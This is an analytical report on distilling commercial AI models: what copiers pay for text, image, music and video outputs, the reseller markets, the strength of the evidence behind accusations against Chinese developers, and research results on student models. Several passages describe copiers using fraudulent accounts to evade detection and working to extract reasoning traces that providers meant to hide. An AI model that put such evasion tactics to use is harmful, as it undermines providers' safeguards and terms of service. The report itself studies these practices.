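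The length of each exchange is less certain than the price. The US agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies and all the American models together. If that means fewer than 100 billion tokens, the 45 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would average at most about 2,200 tokens each, well below Lambert's guess. All the tokens together would then cost less than $1.5 million at $15 per million. The agencies' wording may be loose, but Lambert also presented his figure as rough.

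On any of these assumptions, the answers are cheap compared with human work or with training a leading model, which costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At the earlier example price of $100 per expert solution, $6 million would buy only 60,000 solutions.

### Discounts

Copiers probably paid less than list price. The agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so a heavy user can get far more tokens from it than the same money would buy through the API.

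Sharing subscriptions saves money only if they are heavily used. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which would cost $100 to $250 at the prices above. A $200 monthly subscription for each account would therefore have saved little or nothing on average. It would save a good deal if the same account also served other paying users, or if a few accounts handled most of the exchanges.

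Resellers make that kind of sharing possible. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large market of resellers, known in China as transfer stations, that sell access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than Anthropic charges. Some of them divide a $200 subscription among several customers. A reseller that charges a tenth of the list price has to get $2,000 worth of tokens, at list price, out of that subscription to break even, unless it has another source of income.

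With discounts of this size, Lambert's $2.25 million to $6 million falls to between $225,000 and $1.8 million. But the buyer can't be sure which model it is getting. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found that many were passing off one model as another. On a medical test, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, whereas Google's own service scored almost 84%. A customer who wants a quick answer may put up with that, but a copier could train its student on several million answers from the wrong teacher, and would have to pay for tests to find out.

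Resellers may also sell records of their customers' prompts and answers, all of which pass through the resellers' computers. Several Chinese developers told Qian's readers, in effect, that the cheap access exists to attract customers whose records the reseller can sell. Qian could not verify how often this happens or who buys the records. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source circulate openly on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. If the trade is real, a company could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any prompts. Its c, the cost per exchange, would then depend on what resellers charge for old records and hardly at all on Anthropic's prices.

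### What the token bill leaves out

A copier needs prompts as well as answers, and in Lambert's experience good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers. This is especially true for agents, which need something to act on, such as a runnable copy of a faulty program with tests that show whether a fix works.

Lambert also says that fine-tuning on the bought answers is only the start of a long process. The copier then generates and filters more data and trains the student heavily with reinforcement learning. Some of the bought answers will also be wasted. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse.

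The agencies also point to omitted costs, calling DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek took from American models. This omission matters less than it sounds, because at $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 37 billion tokens to raise the published figure by even a tenth. Salaries and earlier experiments are probably larger omissions.

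The amount of training data these campaigns produced is also easy to overstate. If the three companies had divided the tokens equally, Lambert's range would give each 50 to 133 billion. That is roughly eight to 21 times the fine-tuning set for R1, DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that equal shares would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude." The actual shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than the set it used for R1.

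Not every token in an exchange becomes a training token, either. Interconnects explains that developers often use many tokens to have a model clean or rewrite existing data, and end up with a small amount of good material. Still, 150 to 400 billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning. Olmo 3, the open model that Lambert's colleagues built, used about 20 billion. Even if only a tenth of the extracted tokens were fit for training, MiniMax would have had a respectable set.

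### Which outputs copiers want

Since every token costs the same, an imitator should ask for outputs with high training value per token. The obvious candidates are coding, tool use, reasoning and grading.

Anthropic counted roughly 45 million exchanges, and all but DeepSeek's 150,000 came from campaigns aimed largely at coding and agents. Anthropic considers Claude most distinctive in these areas, and Interconnects also rated it the best available teacher for them in early 2026. Programs are easy to check, and hiring skilled programmers to write them instead of buying a model's answers is expensive. Records of an agent working through a long task, including its mistakes and recoveries, are scarce on the public web.

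The effort copiers made to get models' reasoning shows their interest in it more clearly than the number of exchanges does. In Google's case, OpenAI's case and a later phase of Moonshot's campaign, copiers tried to obtain reasoning that the developer meant to hide, even though they could have had the final answers without that effort. Lambert's explanation is that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

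Grading is a weaker fit. A score takes only a few output tokens and can guide the student's training on a task with no single right answer, but the copier also has to pay for the input, which contains all the work to be scored. DeepSeek is the only company Anthropic accused of using Claude in this way, and the volume was small. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek was extremely unlikely to have connected Claude directly to a reinforcement learning run, because it had spread its access over so many accounts. He guesses that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or preparing a grading model of its own.

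The agencies' list of what DeepSeek copied is more varied and includes legal work, creative and occupational writing, coaching and question answering. The list for Alibaba includes customer service conversations and the creation of images and characters. No program can check whether a short story is good, so copiers who only wanted answers they could check would not have copied outputs like these.

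Developers still have a sensible reason to buy outputs that a program can't easily check. When a program can check the answers, a developer with enough chips can let its student model attempt the task repeatedly and learn from its own successes. That is hard to do with a story or a legal opinion, so the developer needs someone else's examples more. Easy checking makes bought answers easier to filter but also less necessary. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many chips the copier has, and Chinese developers are short of them.

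The censorship exchanges show how much an output's training value can differ from its use value. Few of Claude's ordinary customers would pay for an evasive answer to a question about a Chinese dissident, but a few thousand such answers might be among the most useful outputs DeepSeek bought, because it has to satisfy Chinese regulators.

These patterns are weaker evidence about copiers' motives than they appear. Programmers at an AI company would also use Claude for coding if they only wanted help with their work. The agencies report that MiniMax did this, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve its own software. Anthropic says the traffic it counted differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but nobody outside the company can check how it told the two apart.

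Anthropic's detection method is also biased towards certain outputs. One of the signs Anthropic looks for is content that matches "what is most valuable for training an AI model", so it will tend to find copiers who want coding and reasoning outputs and may miss those who want poems.

### How strong is the evidence?

Almost all the numbers come from companies that say they are victims. SCSP, which is sympathetic to them, warns that the counts are the providers' allegations and that nobody has verified them independently. The counts are also minimums and cover different periods. SCSP's total of 44.8 million exchanges is slightly lower than the sum of its four company figures, 45.35 million, apparently because Anthropic had rounded its February total down to 16 million.

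The accusers have something to gain from describing copying as large and important, because it strengthens the case for protecting American developers from cheaper Chinese rivals. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, saying that the rapid progress of the companies it accused depended "in significant part" on what they had taken from American models. It sent its letter about Alibaba to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek.

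The accusations may still be true, and Anthropic partly explained how it identified the culprits. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the details attached to each request, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. It says it traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence would be persuasive if outsiders could see it, but Anthropic only described it.

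OpenAI published less. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it does not know whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to give more, citing security. OpenAI was a little more specific in an earlier disclosure to a congressional committee, where, according to Just Security, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

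The number of accounts probably overstates the number that copiers controlled. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House have both misread this market. She says most transfer stations exist because students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers in China want to use Claude, and that AI developers are a small part of the clientele. A fraudulent account may therefore carry some distillation traffic without belonging to a developer.

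Other evidence does not depend on the accusers' records. Lambert points out that some Chinese models generate text identifying themselves as Claude, and attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. This doesn't show how the developers got those outputs, which could have come from shared collections or public web pages. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, urging Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts", and cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread.

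The September advisory lists Grok among the victims, but DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that Elon Musk testified in a California court that xAI, an American company, had trained its Grok models on OpenAI's. Musk heads the company that did the copying and was speaking against its interest, and none of the Chinese cases has an admission as direct.

The advisory's details are hard to take at face value. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. At least eight of the twelve seem to have come out after R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have helped train R1, which was already on sale in January.

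DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain some of the earlier entries, such as Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the agencies' own period, which ends in mid-2025.

The claims about Moonshot have similar problems. The agencies say that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected that model. Access to Fable 5 was also interrupted. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, after which Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The list of Moonshot's teacher models includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it required no fraudulent account. The list also gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image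 and Nano Banana as two models, although the second is a nickname for the first.

Mistakes like these make the advisory weak support for claims about which teacher trained which student, though they do not show that the companies are innocent. The agencies may have listed every American model that appeared in a company's traffic or data, and then described them all too loosely as training sources. The advisory's larger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, needs better evidence than a list of model names. Interconnects, looking at Anthropic's more detailed account, did not consider distillation crucial even in the later stages of these companies' training.

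Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter, and Johnson's article on the July campaign includes no reply from Moonshot. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they accuse the companies of using false accounts and breaking the terms of service. Defending distillation as "a standard technique in the industry", as DSHR's Blog describes it, would not answer that accusation.

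## How do the costs differ for images, music and video?

By Lambert's rough figures, the companies that copied Claude would have paid 15 to 37.5 cents per exchange at list price. An image usually costs less than that, and a whole song can too. Video costs more, though its price varies eightfold within one company's range.

### List prices

Some developers charge for a picture by counting it as a number of tokens. Google counts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from Nano Banana 2, one of its image models, as 1,120 tokens and charges $60 per million, or 6.7 cents per picture. A lighter version of the model costs 3.4 cents per picture, and Nano Banana Pro, the most expensive, costs 13.4 cents. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest text models. At that price, 1,120 tokens, or about 840 words,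 cost 5.6 cents, about as much as a picture from Nano Banana 2. The same amount of text from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, costs about a twentieth of a cent.

Google's music model, Lyria 3, costs 4 cents for a 30-second clip and 8 cents for a full song. ElevenLabs, which specialises in generated sound, charges about 8 cents per minute for speech. Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026) lists its music at 30 cents per minute, so a three-minute song costs 90 cents, about 11 times Google's price for a full song.

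Developers usually price video by the second. Google's standard Veo 3.1 costs 40 cents per second with sound. The Fast and Lite versions, also with sound, cost 10 cents and 5 cents per second at 720p, a modest resolution. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists the Chinese model Kling 3.0 at 9 to 17 cents per second, depending on the version and whether the clip has sound.

| One training example | Price | Price of 100,000 |
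|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of text, GPT-6 Astra | $0.05 | $5,000 |
| Picture, Nano Banana 2 | $0.067 | $6,700 |
| Full song, Lyria 3 Pro | $0.08 | $8,000 |
| Picture, Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 | $13,400 |
| Eight-second clip, Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.40 | $40,000 |
| Three-minute song, ElevenLabs | $0.90 | $90,000 |
| Eight-second clip, Kling 3.0 Pro with sound | $1.36 | $136,000 |
| Eight-second clip, Veo 3.1 | $3.20 | $320,000 |

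Video is expensive because each clip contains many tokens. Google charges $17.50 per million tokens for another of its video models, Gemini Omni Flash, about a third of the price of GPT-6 Astra's text. But each second of video counts as 5,792 tokens, so an eight-second clip contains 46,336 tokens and costs 81 cents. A copier probably gets less from those tokens than from the same number of text tokens, because each frame of a video is nearly the same as the one before.

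Google also halves the price of most images for customers who send requests in batches and wait for the results. Someone copying a model can usually wait, and so pays 3.4 cents for a Nano Banana 2 image. Google lists no such discount for Veo or Lyria.

### A hundred thousand video clips

Suppose a copier wants 100,000 eight-second clips from a model that costs 40 cents per second of output. The clips cost $3.20 each, or $320,000 in total. The copier also has to store them, choose the good ones and train a student on them. The figures below for these steps are assumptions unless a source is named.

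Storage adds little to the cost. If each clip is 10 megabytes, the whole set is about a terabyte, and storing it at two cents per gigabyte per month costs about $20 a month. OpenAI charges 10 cents per gigabyte per day to store files in its search tool, which would come to about $100 a day, but nobody would keep a training set there.

Selection costs more for video. A viewer who needs 15 seconds to watch and judge each clip would take about 420 hours to review 100,000 clips, which costs $8,300 at $20 an hour. Rejected clips cost more than the viewer's time. If half the clips are unusable, the copier has to buy 200,000 to end up with 100,000, which doubles the API bill to $640,000.

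The cost of training a video model is harder to estimate. ShareGPT-4o-Image, an image project, trained its student on 91,000 pictures in six hours on a machine with eight chips. That is 48 chip-hours, or about $100 at $2 an hour. By Google's token counts, an eight-second clip is about 41 times as large as a picture. If computing grew in proportion to the amount of data, training on 100,000 clips would take about 2,200 chip-hours and cost about $4,400. A student ten times as large would cost perhaps $44,000. Both figures could easily be several times too low, since long sequences take disproportionately more computing and few developers get a training run right the first time.

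With the larger student and no rejected clips, the total cost is about $372,000, and the clips make up 86% of it. If the copier bought the clips from Veo 3.1 Lite instead, they would cost $40,000, less than half of the new total.

Checking songs costs more than buying them. Google charges only $8,000 for 100,000 songs, but listening to them all, at three minutes each, would take a person 5,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. Judging each song from its first 30 seconds would cut this to about $17,000, which is still twice the price of the songs. Checking 100,000 pictures would cost roughly $3,000, because each takes only a few seconds to judge.

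### Early copies of image generators

The first experiments on copying image generators used generative adversarial networks, a design that newer kinds of model have largely replaced. Each network has a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The two parts improve by training against each other, and the owner normally keeps only the generator afterwards.

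Hu and Pang (2021), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, trained student models on pictures from image generators. One of the teachers was a StyleGAN model trained on 3 million photographs of bedrooms. Using 50,000 of its pictures, they trained a student whose output had an FID of 4.12 against the teacher's output and 6.97 against the real photographs. FID measures the statistical distance between two collections of pictures, and a score of zero means it finds no difference.

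Buying more pictures did little to make the students' output more like real photographs, because the students also learned the ways the generators' pictures differed from real ones. To do better, the researchers had to assume that the copier also had some of the original training photographs and the teacher's discriminator, neither of which an ordinary API customer would have.

The bedroom student was also useful for something its teacher had never done. Hu and Pang trained it further on photographs of classrooms, and it reached an FID of 16.47 against the real ones, compared with 20.34 for a model that started from nothing. (Readers who look up the preprint, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, will find the words "accuracy" and "fidelity" the other way round.)

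At the batch price of 3.4 cents each, 50,000 Nano Banana 2 pictures would cost $1,700. But the StyleGAN model made only bedrooms and took no instructions. Today's customers type a sentence and expect a matching picture, so a copier has to train the student model to follow instructions as well as to generate images.

### Training sets made with GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new image generator built into its GPT-4o model. It later sold access through its API as gpt-image-1, and put the price at roughly 2, 7 or 19 cents for a square image of low, medium or high quality. Within months, several research groups had used the generator to build training sets and released them publicly.

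For *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 91,000 pictures from GPT-4o. GPT-4o made about half from written descriptions alone and the rest by editing existing pictures as instructed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the pictures. Its score rose from 0.76 to 0.80 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

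The student gained more from the edits. Janus-Pro could not edit images before training. Afterward it scored 3.26 on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark, slightly better than a model trained on 1.2 million examples from other sources and clearly better than one trained on 4.1 million.

A month later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a larger set in *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M*. They took three existing collections of edits and had gpt-image-1 redo the pictures in its high-quality mode. At the list price of 19 cents each, 1.5 million pictures would cost $285,000, and more if many of them were larger than the basic square. The researchers also wanted GPT-4o to rewrite the editing instructions to match the new pictures. This was a smaller expense, but they could afford it for only about 10% of one of the three collections.

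Their best student, based on the open model FLUX.1 Kontext, improved from 6.26 to 7.24 on GEdit, another editing test. GPT-4o scored 7.49. The researchers also replaced the part of the student that reads the instructions, which may account for some of the improvement.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers trained an older FLUX model in two separate runs, one on the edits from one of the original collections and the other on GPT-4o's versions of the same edits. The model scored 4.93 on GEdit with the originals and 5.98 with GPT-4o's versions. Because the instructions were the same in both runs, the difference is a fair measure of what GPT-4o's pictures added.

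Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo-4o* that photographs are plentiful and have better light, texture and detail than any generated picture, whereas a good written solution to a difficult problem may not exist until a model or an expert writes it. They conclude that generated pictures are worth having when no suitable photograph exists, as with a train made of playing cards. Photographs also tend to be cluttered, so their captions leave out much of what they show, which makes it hard for a student model to learn which words go with which objects.

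Ye and colleagues built a set of about 179,000 pictures of kinds that photographers rarely supply. It had 38,000 fantasy scenes, 73,000 pictures that combined elements of several others, and 68,000 that followed complicated instructions about numbers, colours and positions. They used it to fine-tune Bagel, an open model already trained on trillions of tokens of text and pictures. On their own test of 280 difficult prompts, Bagel satisfied every condition for 37% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 68% after. GPT-4o did so for 74%.

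They also trained Bagel on the ShareGPT-4o-Image set for comparison. That raised its GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.84, while their own set raised it to about 0.90. They think the ShareGPT set helped less because many of its pictures started from descriptions of real photographs, so GPT-4o was largely remaking pictures that Bagel could have learned from anyway. Their own set also had twice as many pictures, which may have helped.

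| Student | Pictures | Cost at list price | Test | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 91,000 | $1,800–17,000 | GenEval | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 1.5 million | $285,000 | GEdit | 6.26 | 7.24 | 7.49 |
| Bagel | 179,000 | $3,600–34,000 | Echo-4o's own test | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The cost column multiplies the number of pictures by OpenAI's prices. For Janus-Pro and Bagel, it gives a range from low to high picture quality. Money was not much of an obstacle in these cases, because a group with $34,000 could buy enough pictures to bring a free model most of the way to GPT-4o on a demanding test.

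The practice has since spread. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes collecting the outputs of the leading commercial image models as a "rapidly dominant paradigm" for building training data. One example it gives is Pico-Banana-400K, a dataset made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. At the list price of 3.9 cents per image, 400,000 images from that model would cost $15,600.

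### When the API becomes too expensive

Price starts to matter in larger projects. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEdit-12M*, wanted many millions of image edits and judged it "economically prohibitive" to buy that many from commercial models. They instead used open models, which they could run on their own computers. One model proposed suitable edits for each picture, others made them, and a final check removed bad results, leaving 12 million examples.

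The open model UniWorld-V1 scored 6.55 on GEdit after fine-tuning on this set, higher than it scored after training on sets that others had made with commercial teachers. That suggests a free teacher can replace a paid one, at least for editing. However, the comparison favours the larger set because each student went through its training set once, so the one with 12 million examples had far more training than one with a few tens of thousands.

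Whether the API was prohibitive also depends on the buyer. At 3.9 cents each, 12 million edits from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image would cost $468,000, or half that with the batch discount. A university laboratory would struggle to pay this, but a company that could afford MiniMax's estimated token bill of $2.0 million to $4.9 million would not. High prices may therefore stop academic groups, who mostly publish what they make, well before they stop a commercial rival.

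### A result without the working

Copiers of text models worked hard to get reasoning traces, because a final answer alone often teaches a student model little about how to reach it. Images also come without intermediate steps, but this seems to matter less.

The copier has to supply only the prompt and the finished picture, because the student develops its own way of producing the picture during training. Janus-Pro cuts a picture into small patches and replaces each patch with the closest entry in a fixed list, which turns the picture into a sequence of tokens. It then learns to predict those tokens one after another, as it would with text. Bagel and the FLUX models begin with random noise and learn which direction to change it in to reach the finished picture.

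Some planning does stay hidden. Google charges separately for the "text and thinking" that Nano Banana 2 produces along with a picture, so the model may do some of its work in words first. That could help with a diagram or a comic page, where the model has to decide what goes where. A copier who sees only the finished picture would have to find another way to teach the student to plan the layout.

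Unlike copiers of text models, copiers of image models can repair many of their failed examples. When a text model gets a maths problem wrong, the copier usually throws the exchange away, but when an image model draws three watches instead of the four requested, Ye and colleagues change the prompt to three. They write, "There are no invalid images, only invalid text." Changing the prompt doesn't fix ugly pictures or hands with six fingers, but it saves a good deal of money when each picture costs up to 19 cents.

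### Matters of taste

Checking a picture is harder to automate than checking a program, even when the question is factual. Ye and colleagues found that GenEval, which uses object-detection software, often rejected correct pictures of a green hot dog, apparently because the software failed to recognize a hot dog in such an unusual color. For their own test, they used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can check a picture against a list of conditions.

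That is probably more accurate, but the same team designed the test and the training set, and both contain many unusual combinations of objects, numbers and colours. Bagel's large improvement shows that it learned to follow instructions for such combinations, but it is weaker evidence that customers would like the pictures.

People have to look at the pictures to judge which ones they prefer. Chen, Cai and colleagues compared their student's pictures with those of the original Janus-Pro on 52 prompts taken from Twitter posts. Their evaluator preferred the student's picture in 52% of cases and the original's in 21%, and called the rest a tie. But they had only one evaluator, and another might well have chosen differently. A copier who wants to measure preferences reliably has to pay many people to make many comparisons, and pay again for each new version of the student.

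An automatic judge is cheaper than human reviewers. ScaleEdit used an open model to score each edit from 1 to 3 on how well it followed the instruction, left the rest of the picture unchanged, and looked. It kept only edits that scored 3 on the first criterion and at least 2 on the others. Human review of 12 million examples would have been too expensive. However, a student model trained on these edits will reproduce the judge's preferences, and the copier may not notice until customers complain.

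### Outputs that anyone can collect

A copier doesn't have to pay the API price for outputs that customers have published, and people publish pictures, songs and clips far more readily than conversations with a text model. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* reports that 130 million people made more than 700 million pictures with OpenAI's generator in its first week. If they posted 1% of these publicly, a copier could collect 7 million pictures, which would cost $490,000 to generate at medium quality.

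Researchers were collecting pictures in bulk before then. Ye and colleagues mention JourneyDB, a collection of 4 million high-quality pictures from various image models. Hu and Pang had also considered a copier who cannot query the teacher and has only the pictures its owner released. They thought the quality of the copy would depend largely on the number of pictures.

Published outputs are also useful to a copier because people have already selected them. Someone who generates ten pictures and posts only the best one saves the copier from paying for that selection. For music, the selection may be worth more than the outputs themselves, because having people listen to tracks can cost more than generating them.

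People often post generated images without the prompt, but a copier can have another model write one by describing the picture. Chen, Cai and colleagues did this with real photographs to get prompts for GPT-4o. An edit is harder to reconstruct because the copier also needs the original picture, and few people post both versions.

A copier who uses published outputs can't choose their subjects. People post pictures that they find beautiful or funny, and these are good for teaching a student model to make attractive pictures. They are less likely to post pictures like a violin beside two pairs of chopsticks, which Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o make to teach Bagel to count and combine objects. A copier would still have to buy most pictures of that kind, though 68,000 of them cost less than $13,000 even at the highest price.

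Copiers can also use ready-made training sets. Wang and colleagues published their 1.5 million edits, so later copiers can download them for almost nothing. OpenAI may have earned as much as $285,000 when the set was made, but it earns nothing when others train on it afterwards. Collecting files can be risky, because they can carry watermarks that identify them as generated.

### Copying a single style

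A copier may want only a small part of what the teacher model can do. A games studio might want only the look of its watercolour landscapes, and an advertising agency might want only a certain kind of product video. A student built from an open model can already generate landscapes, so it has to learn only the teacher's style.

Hobbyists already adapt open image models to particular styles with small sets of pictures. Assuming a style takes 1,000 examples, which may be more than necessary, the images would cost $134 from Nano Banana Pro. The same number of eight-second clips from Veo 3.1 would cost $3,200.

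In the earlier model of the copier's decision, a perfect copy has to earn more than the cost of N exchanges. N was 2 million for a whole video generator, so at $3.20 per clip the copy would have to earn more than $6.4 million. If N is 1,000, the threshold is $3,200, which a freelance designer might recover on one job. If the owner raised the price tenfold, a small business could still afford the copy.

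Such a copier is also hard to notice, because a busy illustrator might order 1,000 pictures in one style. The illustrator could order them for ordinary work and only later decide to train a model on them.

### What the outputs are worth to customers

An image, song or video can be valuable to a customer but not for training a model, or the reverse. A customer might pay well for a beautiful picture of a mountain lake, but a student model would learn little from it that it couldn't learn from photographs. Hardly anyone would pay for the picture of the violin and the chopsticks except someone training a model.

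The use value of a generated picture can be much higher than its price. Suppose an illustrator charges $300 for a magazine picture, a composer $500 for a short track and a small studio $2,000 for an eight-second clip. These fees are invented, and real ones vary enormously. The customer could instead buy a picture from Nano Banana Pro for 13.4 cents, a song from Lyria 3 for 8 cents or a clip from Veo 3.1 for $3.20. Even if it took 20 attempts to get a usable result, the picture would cost $2.68, the song $1.60 and the clip $64.

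That comparison holds only for customers who would accept either version. Many want a particular artist's work, several rounds of changes, or someone who will take responsibility if something goes wrong. Cheap generation limits what an illustrator can charge for work that a model could do equally well, but has much less effect on the price of other work.

A copier earns very little of this use value. Customers compare the copy with other generators rather than with a film crew, so a clip that saves someone $2,000 of filming still sells for a few dollars or less. These prices are also falling. Google charges 35 cents per second for its older Veo 2 but 5 cents for Veo 3.1 Lite, which adds sound. Falling prices make examples cheaper for the copier but also reduce revenue from the finished copy.

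### Are costlier outputs safer from copying?

If a high price protected a model, video generators would be much safer than text or image generators. There is some evidence that price does protect models. ScaleEdit avoided commercial APIs, and most of the datasets that other groups bought are modest in size. Four of the commercial sets that ScaleEdit lists have between 40,000 and 400,000 examples.

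But this protection depends on the copier having to buy the expensive version. In the earlier model, a video copier who expected to earn $5 million from a perfect copy bought nothing at $4 per clip. At Veo 3.1 Lite's price of 40 cents for eight seconds, the same copier would buy about 3.7 million clips for $1.5 million and gain $2.7 million after paying for them, before fixed costs. A copy of the Lite version would presumably earn less than a copy of the standard one, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a developer who sells a cheap version of a model also sells cheap training data, some of which will help a copier imitate the standard version.

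MiniMax's estimated token bill would buy between 600,000 and 1.5 million clips from the standard Veo 3.1. Whether that is enough to copy a video generator is an open question, because the training sets made with GPT-4o contain still pictures, and a student of a video model also has to learn how things move.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, also known as Nano Banana, among the models that Moonshot used for distillation. If that is right, a price of about 4 cents per image did not deter Moonshot.

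The advisory gives one list of the skills that Moonshot copied from all its teacher models: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics. The list doesn't include image generation. Moonshot may have wanted pictures to train a model to understand images, or its staff may have used Google's model to make illustrations. The advisory doesn't give the number of pictures or name a Moonshot product trained on them.

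The entry for Alibaba includes "image/character creation" among the skills copied, but the teacher models it lists are versions of Claude and GPT-5, which are mainly text models. Alibaba could have used them to write prompts for an image generator or to invent characters for stories, neither of which would copy an image model.

The advisory names no video or music model in its entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or StepFun, although Alibaba and MiniMax both make video generators. High prices are one possible reason. Another is that these companies can train on the enormous amount of real video online, which shows motion more accurately than any generated clip. The agencies may also have looked mainly for copying of text, because the losses American developers had reported involved text.

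For images, the published training sets are better evidence than the advisory because anyone can download them and count the pictures. They show that researchers bought 1.5 million outputs of a leading model at 2 to 19 cents each. A standard Veo clip costs at least 17 times as much as one of those pictures, which may well discourage someone who wants to copy the whole generator. But the price will do little to stop someone who wants one style, can use a cheaper version or finds enough clips already posted online.

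## How good are the copies?

Students trained on GPT-4o's pictures closed most of the gap with their teacher on instruction-following tests. Copiers of text models have had more mixed results, which are easy to misjudge because a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. In the earlier model of the copier's decision, revenue rises in proportion to copy quality, so a copier who overrates the student will spend too much on exchanges and earn less than expected from the finished model.

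### The first copies of ChatGPT

By spring 2023, many people in the technology industry believed that cheap copies had almost caught up with ChatGPT. The makers of one copy, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by making their own copies.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned open models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Most of this text came from conversations that ChatGPT's users had already put online, so collecting it didn't require the API. About 50,000 conversations came from the sharing site ShareGPT, and the rest from a research collection and public chat servers. Some 70 paid raters then compared the copies' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They judged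 about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The copies did much worse on standard tests. On a version of Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before it trained on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards. A smaller model fell from 17% to 10%. The copies also did no better than the models they started from on tests of general knowledge and programming, and training on more conversations didn't help.

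The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. For prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model, before training on ChatGPT's outputs, produced a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. When asked again, ChatGPT produced a list 83% of the time. Nearly all the copy's answers had an authoritative tone. In one example, the best copy explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but got the method completely wrong.

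Raters who don't know the subject, or who have only a few minutes, will miss errors like that. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones. The researchers also excluded programming prompts because the raters couldn't judge them reliably, though customers would soon learn whether the code worked by running it.

Copying a narrower ability worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same models on them. The larger model's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. The set would have cost less than $60 at the price Stanford paid for Alpaca's examples, just under a cent each.

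Their explanation is that a model acquires most of its knowledge during its initial training on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning, on perhaps a thousandth as much text, mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. A student model trained to give answers it has no basis for may learn to guess. Scores rose steadily with the size of the starting model, as expected if this explanation is right.

The researchers concluded that imitators posed little threat to a developer with a much better underlying model, but that a company whose only advantage was its fine-tuning of someone else's open model was easier to copy. They had tried only simple methods, and said a copier might do better by using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning.

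The finding about raters still applies to anyone judging a copy by how it converses. The wider conclusion applies less well now, because copiers can start from far stronger open models and the best training examples include the reasoning as well as the answer.

### What reasoning traces changed

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six models trained on R1's outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples generated using R1. They did not use reinforcement learning on these models, although they expected it would have improved them substantially.

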